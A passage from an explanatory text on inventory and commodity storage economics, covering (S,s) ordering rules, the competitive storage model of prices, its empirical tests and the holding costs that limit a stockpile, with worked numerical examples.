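Between the last two rows, mean demand rises by about 3 percent and S falls by 44 percent. The square-root batch would last about one and a half periods, but the shop can order only at the start of a period, so it has to choose between one period's supply and two. At a mean of 61 it buys for two periods, and at 63 it orders almost every period. The average cost barely changes because the two plans cost nearly the same around this point. A firm's maximum stock can therefore change a lot even when its costs and demand barely change.

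### When an (S,s) rule is not the best

The proofs also need an assumption about shortages. If customers are willing to wait and their waiting costs the shop little, the shop may do better never to order. Suppose a machine costs the shop $100 and a dollar spent next period counts as 95 cents today. Putting off the purchase for one period saves $5. If a waiting customer costs the shop only $4 a period, it gains by delaying again each period, so it never orders.

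Feinberg and Liang turn this into an exact threshold. Let k be the cost per period of one more waiting customer when the queue is already very long, and let α be the discount factor, 0.95 in the example. Over an unlimited future, never ordering is best if:

α ≤ 1 − k/v

Otherwise, an (S,s) rule is best. At a waiting cost of $4, the right-hand side is 0.96, so the shop never orders. At $6, it is 0.94, so the shop follows an (S,s) rule.

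A shop with a closing date may follow an (S,s) rule at first and later stop ordering. With no discounting and a waiting cost of $6 a period, buying a $100 machine for a waiting customer saves at most $96 if 16 periods remain and $102 if 17 remain, so the shop stops ordering for the last 16 periods. This assumes it owes nothing to customers still waiting when it closes.

Feinberg and Lewis (2018), in *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes*, show that an (S,s) rule is best over an unlimited future, whatever the distribution of demand, when future costs carry enough weight. This holds for a discount factor close enough to 1 or for long-run average cost. When the rule fails because shortages are cheap, the shop buys less than the rule would have it buy, so these exceptions give no one a reason to hold an unlimited stock.

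### A maximum order size

A supplier may be able to deliver at most an amount B at a time. If orders have no fixed cost, this limit changes the shop's rule only slightly. The shop still orders up to S when it can, and otherwise orders B.

With a fixed cost and a cap on order size, it isn't always best to keep s and S and order the maximum whenever S is out of reach. Wijngaard found cases where this rule fails to be the best in 1972, as did Shaoxiang and Lambrecht in 1996. Part of the reason is that a capped order may be too small to justify the fixed cost. Shaoxiang and Lambrecht proved that there is a level above which the shop shouldn't order, and that it should order the maximum once its stock is at least B below that level. In between, the best choice can be complicated.

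Rossi and colleagues studied this middle range. It had been an open question since 2000 whether there is always a single cutoff, with ordering best at every stock level below it and at none above. They found a numerical example with no such cutoff, so the answer is no. They also show that when there is a single cutoff, the best plan uses several pairs of s and S, each for a different range of stock. Cases without a single cutoff were extremely rare in their large computational study, and no period needed more than six pairs. Wijngaard's simple rule also performed well, so a manager loses little by using it.

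The cap limits how fast the stock can grow but not how large it can become. A shop that can buy only 65 units a period could accumulate thousands if it kept buying more than it sold. In Rossi and colleagues' model, adding a unit to a very large stock still costs nh, so the holding cost limits the stock just as it does without the cap.

### A steel wholesaler

Hall and Rust (1999), in *An Empirical Model of Inventory Investment by Durable Commodity Intermediaries*, compared this kind of theory with detailed, high-frequency records from a US steel wholesaler. The firm suits the comparison because it does very little processing. It makes its money mainly by buying steel at wholesale prices and reselling it, so its stock doesn't also have to supply a production line.

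The records show that the firm bought and sold infrequently, that its orders were more volatile than its sales, and that it occasionally ran out of stock. We would expect this of a firm with a fixed cost per order, which lets its stock run down and then buys in bulk. But its order sizes also varied considerably, and the ratio of its stock to its sales was unstable, which is harder to explain with fixed values of s and S. Under a fixed rule, order sizes differ only by how far the stock has dropped below s when the firm orders, so they vary a lot only if single sales are large.

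Speculation is another explanation, since the firm may buy extra steel when it seems cheap. Hall and Rust modeled the firm as a speculative trader that chooses when and how much to buy, and reported that the best trading strategy closely approximates the firm's behavior for individual products.

Hall and Rust (2007), in *The (S,s) policy is an optimal trading strategy*, proved that such a trader should still follow an (S,s) rule, as long as it doesn't expect to lose by selling. It is sufficient that today's retail price is at least as high as the discounted wholesale price the trader expects next period. If the firm sells steel at $500 a tonne and expects to replace it for $480, the condition holds. If it expects to pay $520, and discounting takes off only a few dollars, it may do better to turn customers away and keep the steel. The levels s and S can change with the wholesale price, so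 order sizes can vary widely even when the firm follows the rule exactly.

This is good evidence for the form of the rule, though from only one firm in one trade, and weaker evidence about what limits the stock. A wholesaler might stop buying because storage and interest are expensive or because it expects steel to get cheaper, and a model that includes both reasons could fit its orders well whichever matters more.

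## The competitive storage model of commodity prices

The steel wholesaler in the last section was one buyer in a large market. When many traders store the same crop, their buying and selling moves the price. Storing grain raises this year's price, and selling it next year lowers the price then. The competitive storage model of Gustafson and of Deaton and Laroque includes both effects and gives how much the whole market will store.

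### Who stores, and when

The harvest is random each year. The supply z is the harvest plus what survives of last year's stock. Traders store an amount x and consumers buy the rest, at a price F(z − x) that falls as they buy more. The traders care only about their average profit, and each is too small to affect the price.

A trader who stores a tonne pays today's price p and the storage charge k. Next year she has 1 − δ of a tonne left to sell, and a dollar then is worth 1/(1 + r) today. She expects a profit if

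(1 − δ)/(1 + r) × (expected next price) − k > p

A profit like this attracts buyers, whose purchases raise today's price and lower next year's expected price until the profit is gone. If traders expect a loss instead, they sell everything they have. They would also sell some of next year's crop at today's high price, but it hasn't been harvested yet. Once stocks reach zero, traders can't push today's price down any further.

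QuantEcon's *Commodity Prices*, an online lecture, derives the equilibrium from these two cases with no interest or storage charge. Cafiero, Bobenrieth and Bobenrieth include both costs in a chapter of a book edited by Prakash (2011), *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets*:

p = the larger of F(z) and (1 − δ)/(1 + r) × (expected next price) − k

The market therefore has two regimes, separated by a threshold price p*. This threshold is the discounted price that traders expect next year if they carry nothing over, less k. Above p*, nobody stores and the price is F(z). Below p*, traders hold stock, and they must expect the price to rise enough to cover the cost of holding it. If wheat costs $200 a tonne, interest is 5 percent, 2 percent of the grain spoils and the storage charge is $6, next year's expected price must be about $221. The $21 rise is close to (r + δ)p + k, the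 holding cost of a tonne.

The stock is limited differently here than for the workshop or the bakery. The competitive model limits only the total stock, because each extra tonne in store narrows the gap between this year's price and next year's until the gap no longer covers the holding cost. The model doesn't determine how much a small trader stores, since her tenth tonne is worth as much to her as her first. As McLaren (1992) remarks in *Speculation on Primary Commodities*, it makes no prediction about how the stock is divided among traders.

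### Two years worked by hand

Suppose the market closes after next year, when traders sell whatever they have left. The demand curve is F(c) = 2 − c, the average harvest is 1, nothing spoils, and a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today. If traders store x, today's price is 2 − z + x and next year's expected price is 1 − x. They stop buying when

2 − z + x = 0.95(1 − x) − k

which gives

x = (z − 1.05 − k)/1.95

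or zero if that is negative.

| Storage charge k | Threshold price | Supply at which storage starts | Stored when supply is 1.3 | Price when supply is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.103 | 0.803 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.051 | 0.751 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.700 |

Under the square-root rule, a higher holding cost shrinks the stock but never brings it to zero. In the competitive storage model, a charge of 0.25 ends storage completely when supply is 1.3. A trader in this model holds grain only for the gain in price, which on the first unit is at most 0.25 (0.95 minus 0.70), so the charge leaves her no reason to store any.

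Even free storage has a limit in this example. With no interest and no charge, traders would store 0.15 out of a supply of 1.3, which makes the price 0.85 in both years and leaves nothing to gain from storing more. (Over an endless future, the model needs r + δ to be positive as well.)

Decay discourages storage slightly less than a storage charge that makes storage start at the same supply, because grain that rots never reaches the market to depress next year's price. If 5 percent of the grain spoiled and k stayed at 0.05, storage would start at a supply of about 1.15, and traders would store 0.082 out of a supply of 1.3. If nothing spoiled but the charge were high enough for storage to start at the same point, they would store only 0.078.

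### More years ahead

Real markets don't close after two years. Next year's traders will also be able to store, so next year's price depends on what they expect for the year after. Instead of solving for a single price, the model has to solve for a whole function p(z), which gives the price at every level of supply:

p(z) = the larger of F(z) and (1 − δ)/(1 + r) × E[p(H + (1 − δ)x(z))] − k

Here H is next year's harvest, E is the average over possible harvests, and x(z) is the stock, which equals z minus what consumers buy at the price p(z). The unknown function p appears on both sides of the equation.

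One way to find it is to extend the two-year example one year at a time. Suppose each harvest is either 0.7 or 1.3, with equal probability, and k is 0.05.

| Years left, counting this one | Threshold price | Stored when supply is 1.3 | Price when supply is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.103 | 0.803 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.146 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.161 | 0.861 |
| 5 | 0.977 | 0.166 | 0.866 |
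| 6 | 0.979 | 0.167 | 0.867 |

The changes shrink quickly, and with an endless future traders store about 0.17. They store more than in the two-year case because, if next year's harvest is good, the traders of that year will buy some of it and keep the price from falling to 0.70. This raises the price at which today's traders expect to sell. The effect depends on harvests varying. If every harvest were certain to be exactly 1, adding a third year would leave the stock at 0.103. Variable harvests can therefore make a market store more, even though the traders in this model don't mind risk.

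In the Prakash chapter, Cafiero and his co-authors prove that a higher interest rate, a higher storage charge or a general improvement in harvests never raises the stock that traders hold at a given supply. They also prove that making harvests more variable around the same average never lowers that stock if the demand curve is straight or bends the usual way, steepening as goods become scarce.

### Why prices spike

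The table follows the same market through four harvests, starting with empty stores and assuming an endless future.

| Year | Harvest | Price if nobody could store | Supply with storage | Stored | Price with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The harvests in years 2 and 3 are equally bad, but the price is 15 percent higher in year 3 because traders sold the last of the stock in year 2. A price spike therefore needn't coincide with an unusually bad harvest. In the model, such a mismatch occurs with perfectly rational traders whenever a shortage follows a stockout, though the Prakash chapter notes that people often take it as evidence of irrational speculation.

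Storage also makes the distribution of prices lopsided. Good and bad harvests are equally likely and equally far from the average, but storage raises the lowest price from 0.70 to 0.87 without lowering the highest. Deaton and Laroque attribute the "sharp upward flares" in commodity prices to this asymmetry, because traders can always add to their stocks but can't draw on them once they are empty.

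Finally, storage links one year's price to the next, so the price in year 2 depends on the harvest in year 1 even though the two harvests are independent. This link disappears when stores are empty. The expected price next year is then the same however high today's price is, so traders expect a large fall after an extreme spike. Deaton and Laroque (1996), in *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics*, accept that speculators can create a link between years but dispute that this explains why the link in real prices is so strong.

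### Solving the model on a computer

Because storage can't be negative, the relation between harvests and prices has a bend in it, and Deaton and Laroque (1995), in *Estimating a Nonlinear Rational Expectations Commodity Price Model with Unobservable State Variables*, warn against treating it as a straight line. With most demand curves and harvests, nobody can write the price function down as a formula. QuantEcon finds it by repeated approximation:

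1. Choose a list of supply levels, and guess a price for each. The demand curve F will do as a first guess.
2. At each supply level, find the price that satisfies the equilibrium condition if next year's prices follow the guess.
3. Join up the new prices to make a new guess, and repeat until the prices almost stop changing.

Starting from F, each round is the same as adding a year to the horizon in the earlier table.

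The price function is hard to approximate at the corner where storage starts. In the two-year example with k = 0.05, the price falls by 1 for each extra unit of supply below 1.10, and by only 0.49 above it. A straight line between the prices at supplies of 1.0 and 1.2 gives a price of about 0.926 at a supply of 1.10, when the correct price is 0.900. With points only 0.02 apart, the error is at most 0.003. The next round of the calculation uses these approximate prices to work out what traders expect, so the error spreads.

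This has caused trouble in practice. Deaton and Laroque fitted smooth curves, called cubic splines, through fairly few points. When Cafiero repeated their calculations in 2002, adding even a few points dramatically changed the estimated demand and storage costs. In the Prakash chapter, he and his co-authors kept the splines but used many more points to follow the price closely near the corner.

Another solution is to put the points where the corner is. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Stochastic Trends in Commodity Prices* (2020) moves the points after each round to concentrate them on the supplies at which traders hold stock. Gouel, Ma and Stachurski (2023), in *Interest Rate Dynamics and Commodity Prices*, start from a list of stocks instead of supplies. For a stock of 0.1 in the two-year example, next year's expected price is 0.9, so today's price must be 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05,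 or 0.805. Consumers buy 1.195 at that price, and adding the stock gives a supply of 1.295. This method takes no trial and error, and a stock of zero gives the corner exactly. Gouel and colleagues report errors of less than 0.025 percent in the quantity consumed when they use 100 stock levels.

### When an equilibrium exists

The repeated approximation works because next year's prices count for less than today's. Starting from two different guesses, each round shrinks the largest gap between the two price functions to at most (1 − δ)/(1 + r) times its previous size. If this factor is 0.95, at most 60 percent of the gap remains after ten rounds and 8 percent after fifty. Both guesses converge to the same function, so there is exactly one solution. The argument works only if (1 − δ)/(1 + r) is less than 1, that is, if r + δ is positive.

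The model depends on the real interest rate, after inflation, which is sometimes negative. Gouel and colleagues estimate that the one-year real US rate averaged 0.6 percent between 1962 and 2022, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. While the rate is negative, a single round of the calculation may widen the gap between two guesses at the solution. Gouel and colleagues prove that there is still exactly one solution if the gap shrinks over many rounds, which it does if the decay rate plus the yield on bonds of very long maturity is positive. The stock can then stay finite even through long periods of negative rates.

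In their model, an unexpected one-year rise in an otherwise constant interest rate makes holding grain more expensive, so traders store less and the price drops immediately. In every later year the price is at least as high as it would have been without the rise, because traders carried less grain over.

Chambers and Bailey (1996), in *A Theory of Commodity Price Fluctuations*, prove that there is also a unique equilibrium when one year's harvest conditions affect the next year's, or when conditions follow a seasonal pattern. All these results concern equilibria in which the same rule sets the price every year. Gouel and colleagues note that the results don't rule out other equilibria, including bubbles.

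Continuous-time versions let the owner of the good sell at any moment instead of once a year. Karimi, Salavati and Adibi (2026), in *Storage Options and Endogenous Commodity Prices in Continuous Time*, treat a stored good as an option, since its owner can wait for a better price. In their solution, the owner should sell immediately under some market conditions and wait under the others. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the average growth rate in their supply process is no more than r + δ, but they need a further condition to prove it is unique. In their calculations, a higher interest rate makes owners sell in more situations, while more volatile conditions make the right to wait more valuable but hardly change when owners sell. An earlier continuous-time model by Trofimov, which they cite, also has conditions in which nobody trades.

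### The largest stock

With a straight demand curve and a positive storage charge, a huge harvest can make the model's price negative. Cafiero and his co-authors rule this out in the Prakash chapter by assuming that people can throw grain away for free. Free disposal also limits the stock. If z* is the smallest supply at which the price is zero, traders never store more than z* minus the amount consumers take when grain is free.

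In the two-year example, consumers take 2 units at a price of zero. Suppose this year's supply is more than consumers and traders together want, even when grain is free, and next year's harvest will be 0.7 or 1.3. With a storage charge of k = 0.05, traders store at most 1.19 units. At that stock, a good harvest would make the stored grain worthless, and a bad one would give a price of about 0.105. The average is just under 0.053, which is worth 0.05 today, the same as the charge. The maximum stock falls to 0.98 at a charge of 0.15 and to 0.77 at a charge of 0.25.

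This maximum depends on k being positive. If storage costs nothing apart from interest and decay, an owner of free grain loses nothing by keeping it and may be able to sell it after a bad harvest. The price then never reaches zero, and traders never throw grain away. The stock still stays finite, because consumers buy more when the price is low and harvests are limited.

The market would need a supply of 3.19, more than twice its best harvest, to reach the maximum stock of 1.19. The stock that builds up over a long run of good years is usually a more relevant limit, and McLaren calculates it for a simple case. The harvest is 60 units three years in four, and otherwise a drought cuts it to 20. Without storage, the price would be 40 in a normal year and 80 in a drought. A tenth of the stock spoils each year, interest is about 3 percent and the storage charge is 1. Traders sell their whole stock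 in a drought. They add to it in each normal year that follows, but by less each time, so it approaches a limit.

| Case | Normal price without storage | Expected profit on the first unit stored | Limit of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 40 | 2.65 | 10.3 |
| No storage charge | 40 | 3.65 | 14.2 |
| All prices 20 higher | 60 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| All prices 20 lower | 20 | 5.19 | 20.2 |

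The profits follow from McLaren's figures. In the basic example, the expected price next year is 50 if nobody stores, which is worth 43.65 today after interest and spoilage. A unit costs 40 to buy and 1 to store, so the profit is 2.65. In these four cases, the limit is proportional to the profit, at about 3.9 units of stock per unit of profit. A storage charge of 3.65, about 9 percent of the normal price, would therefore eliminate the profit and end storage.

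The limit is far more sensitive to holding costs in this model than under the square-root rule. At a price of 40, removing the storage charge lowers the total holding cost by about a sixth. This would raise the stock by about 9 percent under the square-root rule, but it raises the limit here by 38 percent. When all prices are 20 higher, a drought still raises the price by 40, but interest and spoilage cost more per unit because the grain is worth more, so almost no grain is stored.

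Even in the basic example, the stock reaches only about a quarter of the 40 units that a drought removes. Traders stop there because storing another unit would lose them money on average, however useful it might be in a drought.

Lack of space can also limit the stock. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Stochastic Trends in Commodity Prices* adds a third regime to the model by capping storage at C units. In this regime the stores are full and the price is F(z − C). Traders expect to profit from storing more but have nowhere to put the grain.

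### When one storer has market power

A single firm that does all the storing has a further reason to stop. Each unit it buys raises the price of everything it is buying this year and lowers the price of everything it will sell next year. In the two-year example, the firm's expected profit from storing x is:

x × [0.95(1 − x) − k − (2 − z + x)]

Competing traders store until the bracketed term is zero. The firm makes the most money by storing exactly half as much. At a supply of 1.3 and a storage charge of 0.05, it stores 0.051 instead of 0.103. Tripling the charge to 0.15 would reduce competing traders' stock by the same amount. The firm still starts storing at a supply of 1.10, because the first unit has almost no effect on the price.

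When n equal firms each choose their stock with the others' choices in mind, together they hold n/(n + 1) of the competitive stock. McLaren proves that the same fraction holds over an infinite horizon in his model, after any given run of good harvests. With two firms, the limit in his basic example falls from 10.3 units to 6.9, or from 14.2 to 9.5 without a storage charge. Prices vary more because the firms buy less grain in good years, which leaves less available in a drought.

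As rivals enter, the firms' profits shrink faster than their effect on the stock, falling roughly with the inverse square of the number of firms. Without a storage charge, a firm just coming out of a drought expects future profits of about 207 with one rival and about 4 with nineteen. So even a small fixed cost of entry, such as building a grain elevator, can keep the number of firms low.

McLaren's proof assumes a linear demand curve and a cap on each firm's storage space, although firms never reach the cap. The model also predicts that firms drift toward holding equal stocks, which he says doesn't look much like the real world. He notes that Williams and Wright found much larger differences between monopoly and competition with a curved demand curve. The simple fraction may not hold in that case.

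Market power can also lead to more storage. According to *Monopoly Behaviour with Speculative Storage* (Mitraille and Thille, 2008), Newbery showed in 1984 that a monopoly storer would smooth out harvests more than competing traders do, the opposite of McLaren's finding. McLaren describes Newbery's firm as a large producer as well as a storer. This may explain the difference, since a producer who keeps grain off the market also raises the price of the rest of his crop.

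Mitraille and Thille study a monopoly producer that can't store its output, in a market where competing traders can. The traders add to demand when they buy and compete with the monopolist when they sell. Stockouts are rarer than with competing producers, but prices vary more. In some conditions the monopolist sets the price exactly at the level where traders stop storing, so that they have no stock to compete with in the next period.

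## Tests of the competitive storage model against price and quantity data

In the competitive storage model, a high price this year makes a high price next year more likely, as long as traders are holding stock. Actual prices show a very strong link of this kind. Gouel and Legrand (2015), in *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Trending Commodity Prices*, measured the correlation between one year's inflation-adjusted price and the next year's for thirteen commodities from 1900 to 2011. A correlation of 0 would mean that this year's price is no guide to next year's, and 1 that it is a perfect guide. It was 0.70 for sugar and between 0.82 and 0.95 for the other twelve.

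Economists have argued since the early 1990s about whether storage can make prices as persistent as they are in the data. The question bears on holding costs because traders carry more stock from one year to the next when storage is cheap, which ties the two years' prices more closely together.

### Deaton and Laroque's tests

Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, tested the competitive storage model on the prices of thirteen commodities. Under the model, one year's price should be related to the next year's only if the first year's price is below the threshold. For most of the commodities, both the average and the variance of the next year's price behaved as the model predicts.

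This was encouraging but not decisive, since other models of prices can produce the same pattern. Deaton and Laroque also simulated the storage model with several sets of costs and demand curves, but the simulated prices were far less persistent than real ones. They tried only a limited range of values, so others might have worked better.

In their papers of 1995 and 1996 they searched for the values that fit best. The method uses only prices:

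1. Choose a demand curve and a storage cost, and solve the model for the price at each level of supply.
2. For each year's actual price, calculate the average and variance of next year's price.
3. Score how likely the next actual price was, treating it as normally distributed.
4. Change the demand curve and storage cost, and repeat until the total score is as high as possible.

Researchers can't estimate both the demand curve and the size of harvest swings from prices alone. If harvests vary twice as much and consumers respond twice as strongly to price, prices are the same. Deaton and Laroque therefore set the size of harvest swings arbitrarily. They also assumed that decay was the only physical cost of storage.

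The best-fitting model with harvests independent from year to year couldn't match the persistence of real prices. When the model included a tendency for good harvests to follow good ones, nearly all of the persistence came from the harvests and almost none from storage. Deaton later called the theory "wildly at odds with the evidence" (quoted in the Prakash chapter), though he also thought some part of it must be correct.

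### The effect of a finer grid

Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2011), in *The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model*, repeated Deaton and Laroque's estimates with the same data and method but calculated the price function at many more levels of supply. As in Cafiero's 2002 work, this change alone gave quite different results, this time for most of the commodities.

They also tried a version with a constant storage charge and no decay. Prices supported this version for seven of the twelve commodities (coffee, copper, jute, maize, palm oil, sugar and tin), where the persistence of real prices matched what the fitted model implied.

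Legrand (2023) reproduced the main estimates in Cafiero et al.'s "The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model", so the result doesn't come from a programming mistake. But he found the estimates sensitive to the choice of statistical method and to the use of yearly average prices. Averaging can make prices look more persistent than they are, so it may account for some of the persistence that economists were trying to explain. For instance, a shortage that lasts from July to the following June raises the average price of two calendar years, although it belongs to a single crop year.

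Even with a finer grid, the model doesn't easily produce highly persistent prices. Gouel and Legrand simulated a market in which harvests vary by 5 percent around their average and interest is 5 percent. They assumed that a 1 percent rise in price reduces consumption by 0.05 percent, a leading estimate for staple crops. Even with no storage charge, the correlation was below 0.8 in at least 95 percent of the simulated centuries. It reached 0.8 in one century in twenty only when the same price rise reduced consumption by about 0.037 percent or less.

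If storage has to account for all the persistence in prices, the model will therefore fit best with a storage charge close to zero, whatever storage really costs. This happened when Gouel and Legrand fitted the model to their thirteen price series without allowing for a long-run trend. The estimated annual charge was less than 1 percent of the average price for every commodity except palm oil, and exactly zero for rice, tea and wheat. In the fitted model, eleven of the thirteen markets never ran out of stock in 112 years. The model also put the long-run average price of wheat 80 percent above the average in the data, as if the whole period had been one of unusual plenty.

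### Estimates for four food crops

In the Prakash chapter, Cafiero and his co-authors applied the corrected method to the prices of maize, wheat, rice and sugar from 1900 to 2010. They set the real interest rate at 2 percent. They tried to estimate the decay rate, but the estimate was never significantly different from zero, so they left it out and estimated only the storage charge and the demand curve.

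The method produced estimates for maize and sugar. For wheat and rice, it did not converge; the estimates drifted toward a vertical demand curve, which would mean that consumers don't respond to price. The estimated storage charge was about 0.7 percent of the average price for maize and 4 percent for sugar. Maize stocks never ran out, because the threshold price at which they would was about 3.5 times the average and no actual price came near it. Sugar stocks ran out in 22 of the 111 years.

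The model's fit was checked by simulating 300,000 years of prices for each crop, cutting them into 111-year stretches to match the length of the real record, and comparing the two. The real correlation was higher than in 57 percent of the simulated stretches for maize and 69 percent for sugar, so neither was unusual. Only the average price of sugar fell outside the middle 90 percent of simulated values. But these measures vary widely by chance over 111 years, so a model can pass this test without being very accurate.

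All four price series have an obvious downward trend, which the model cannot explain. Removing a steady trend from the prices of 1949 to 2010 made the method work for all four crops, with storage charges between 2 and 6 percent of the average price. Each crop ran out of stock in 3 to 9 of the 62 years. The only feature that didn't fit was the persistence of maize prices, which was higher than in 99 percent of the simulated stretches.

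The model was also used to forecast wheat prices, each time with data only up to the year before. The forecast probability of a price at least as high as the actual one was about 15 percent for 2007 and about 9 percent for 2008. The model therefore didn't predict the food crisis, but prices that high were quite possible under it.

### Allowing for trends

When researchers remove a trend before fitting the storage model, they have to choose the trend themselves. Gouel and Legrand estimated the trend and the model together, and compared a straight trend with two kinds of curve. For all thirteen commodities, at least one version with a trend fit better than the version without one, even after a penalty for the extra flexibility.

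The estimated storage charge rose for ten of the thirteen commodities, and most markets now ran out of stock occasionally. For maize, the charge rose from 0.1 to 3.3 percent of the average price, and the number of stockouts rose from 0 to 12. The model still couldn't reproduce the prices of bananas, jute or tea.

Gouel and Legrand estimate that the real price of wheat fell steadily, by about 1.3 percent a year, but the traders in their model ignore this trend when they decide how much to store. At the average price, the fitted model implies that the price of wheat will rise by about 4.8 percent over the next year once the trend is included. This doesn't even cover interest at 5 percent, so a trader who had noticed the trend wouldn't store any.

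*Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Stochastic Trends in Commodity Prices* avoids the problem by letting the price trend move at random. Traders can't predict the trend's next move, so they lose nothing by ignoring it. In monthly prices of coffee, cotton, aluminium and natural gas, the random trend accounted for most of the variation. This is a hard test for the storage model, because the trend can account for price movements that storage caused. Even so, the model with storage fit significantly better than the same model without it. The estimated cost of storage varied considerably among the four commodities. Storage capacity was assumed, because the prices didn't contain enough information to estimate it.

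Wright, Zeng and their co-authors (2021) trace the trend in prices to a trend in production, and build a model in which traders take it into account. They consider it the first empirical model to deal fully with how trends affect storage decisions.

### Adding quantities

A model can fit prices well and still be wrong about stocks. Kleppe and Oglend (2017), in *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model*, fitted a version of the model to monthly natural gas prices and used it to estimate how much gas was in storage each month. They compared these estimates with the amounts actually stored, which they had not used in the fitting, and found a relatively strong correspondence. They also allowed supply shocks to last more than one period. In simulations with such shocks, Deaton and Laroque's method appeared to underestimate the persistence of prices, and its errors didn't seem to shrink as the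 amount of data grew.

In the working paper *The Role of Storage in Commodity Markets*, Gouel and Legrand (2022) fitted the storage model to quantities as well as prices. They combined maize, rice, soybeans and wheat into one world total measured in calories, and used yearly data on price, expected price, consumption, production and unexpected changes in yield. In their model, farmers plant more when they expect higher prices, and both prices and quantities have trends. The model has one demand shock, which can last for years, and three supply shocks: changes in yield that farmers can foresee at planting, changes in yield that they can't, and changes in their costs.

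The model is so complicated that it is hard to fit directly. Instead, the same ordinary statistical analysis of supply and demand was run on the real data and on data simulated from the model, and the model was adjusted until the two sets of results were as close as possible.

Storage accounted for 42 percent of the correlation between one year's price and the next. The long-run trend in prices accounted for about a third, lasting demand shocks for 20 percent and supply shocks for the remaining 5 percent. Earlier studies had tended to attribute either all of this correlation or none of it to storage. If storage has to explain less than half of the correlation, the model no longer has to assume that storage costs almost nothing.

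The fit's one clear weakness is that prices are closely correlated with production and consumption in the model, but much less so in the real data.

The published version, by Gouel and Legrand (2025), retains the main conclusions. According to its abstract, the model matches most features of the data, including the persistence of prices, and supply shocks are the main cause of market movements. The 42 percent figure is in the working paper's abstract but not the published one, so the exact share is less certain than the finding that storage explains part of the persistence.

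### How large the holding costs are

The table compares the storage charges from the Prakash chapter, for 1949 to 2010, with those from Gouel and Legrand's best-fitting trends, for 1900 to 2011. The assumed interest rate is 2 percent in the first study and 5 percent in the second. All costs are yearly and given as percentages of the average price.

| Crop | Storage charge, 1949–2010 | Charge plus 2% interest | Storage charge, 1900–2011 | Charge plus 5% interest |
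|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 3.5% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Wheat | 2.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Rice | 3.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Sugar | 5.9% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 7.4% |

The two studies' estimates of the storage charge for rice differ widely, but their totals for storage and interest are close for rice and sugar. For maize and wheat, the totals differ by two or three percentage points. Prices depend mainly on the total cost of holding a tonne, so a researcher who assumes a higher interest rate will tend to find a lower storage charge. A total of 4 to 8 percent a year is a reasonable summary, though much of it is the assumed interest rate.

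The estimates are also imprecise. In the first study, the margin of error around sugar's storage charge includes zero. A third study gives the sugar estimate some support. Cafiero and others (2015) used prices from 1921 to 2009 and estimated the charge at 2.2 percent, close to Gouel and Legrand's 2.4 percent.

Gouel and Legrand cite a report by the World Bank and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization that put the cost of storing wheat in the United States at $24.24 a tonne in 2009, or around 10 percent of its price. This direct measurement is more than four times the larger of the two estimates for wheat in the table. The models may be wrong, since any persistence in prices that they wrongly attribute to storage lowers the estimated cost. But part of the gap could reflect a real benefit of holding wheat. A mill with wheat on hand doesn't have to stop work when a delivery is late, so it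 may store wheat even when the expected rise in price doesn't cover the full cost. Estimates based on prices include only the cost that remains after subtracting this benefit.

They also do little to distinguish a storage charge from decay. Suppose the average price is 1 and interest is 2 percent. With a charge of 0.04, traders store at the average price only if they expect about 1.061 next year. With decay of 3.85 percent a year instead, they would need to expect the same price. The effects differ only when the price is far from average. At a price of 0.5, traders need to expect 0.551 if they pay the charge and 0.530 if they lose grain to decay.

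That difference of about 0.02 is small compared with the usual errors in forecasting prices. Gouel and Legrand's detrended figures for wheat imply a typical error of about 0.2. Even if forecasts were twice as accurate at low prices, detecting the difference reliably would take about a hundred years of prices that low. Grain could therefore decay in storage even though estimates of decay were never significant. Most studies choose one kind of cost in advance. Deaton and Laroque used decay, as did Kleppe and Oglend, while Gouel and Legrand used a charge. Warehouse fees provide better evidence for a charge. According to Gouel and Legrand, the 2011 paper by Cafiero and colleagues lists several commodities whose storage fee per unit stayed constant over time.

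How often stocks run out is even less certain, because no one counts stockouts directly. Mills and ports always keep some working stock, so stores are never empty. The studies count a stockout in any year when the price was above the estimated threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change the count a lot. The models in the Prakash chapter, fitted to data for 1949 to 2010, imply that in the long run stocks would run out in about 15 percent of years for maize, 10 percent for wheat, 11 percent for rice and 7 percent for sugar. For wheat, that study found 8 stockouts in 62 years, and Gouel and Legrand found 1 in 112 years. The estimates for sugar without a trend use data for almost the same years, but one study found that stocks ran out about one year in five and the other about one year in 37.

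## Which holding costs set a limit on a stockpile and which do not

The price tests could barely distinguish a storage charge from decay, because both raise the cost of holding a tonne at ordinary prices. But the two costs behave differently when a stock becomes very large, so they differ in whether they can limit its size.

### The cost of one more unit

The net cost of holding a unit worth P for one period is its user cost:

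User cost = (r + δ + λ − g)P + k

The holding cost has four parts: interest r, decay δ, the chance of loss λ and the storage charge k. The new term, g, is the unit's own return, or what it earns or reproduces just by being held, as a share of its value. The $40 spare part in the first section earns nothing on the shelf, so its user cost equals its holding cost, $4 a year.

A holder has a chosen limit if, beyond some size of stock, every further unit has a benefit smaller than its user cost. For the workshop, that benefit is the expected saving from another spare, and for grain traders it is the expected rise in price.

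### Flat charges and costs that follow the price

Suppose the xth unit of a stock is worth $100/x a year to its holder, so the tenth unit is worth $10 and the hundredth $1. At a flat charge of $2 per unit a year, she holds 50 units, and at 50 cents she holds 200. Any positive flat charge limits her stock, because the benefit of another unit falls toward zero as the stock grows.

The result changes if the benefit stops falling. If she can always rent out a unit for $1 a year, she still stops at 50 units when the charge is $2, but she never stops when it is 50 cents.

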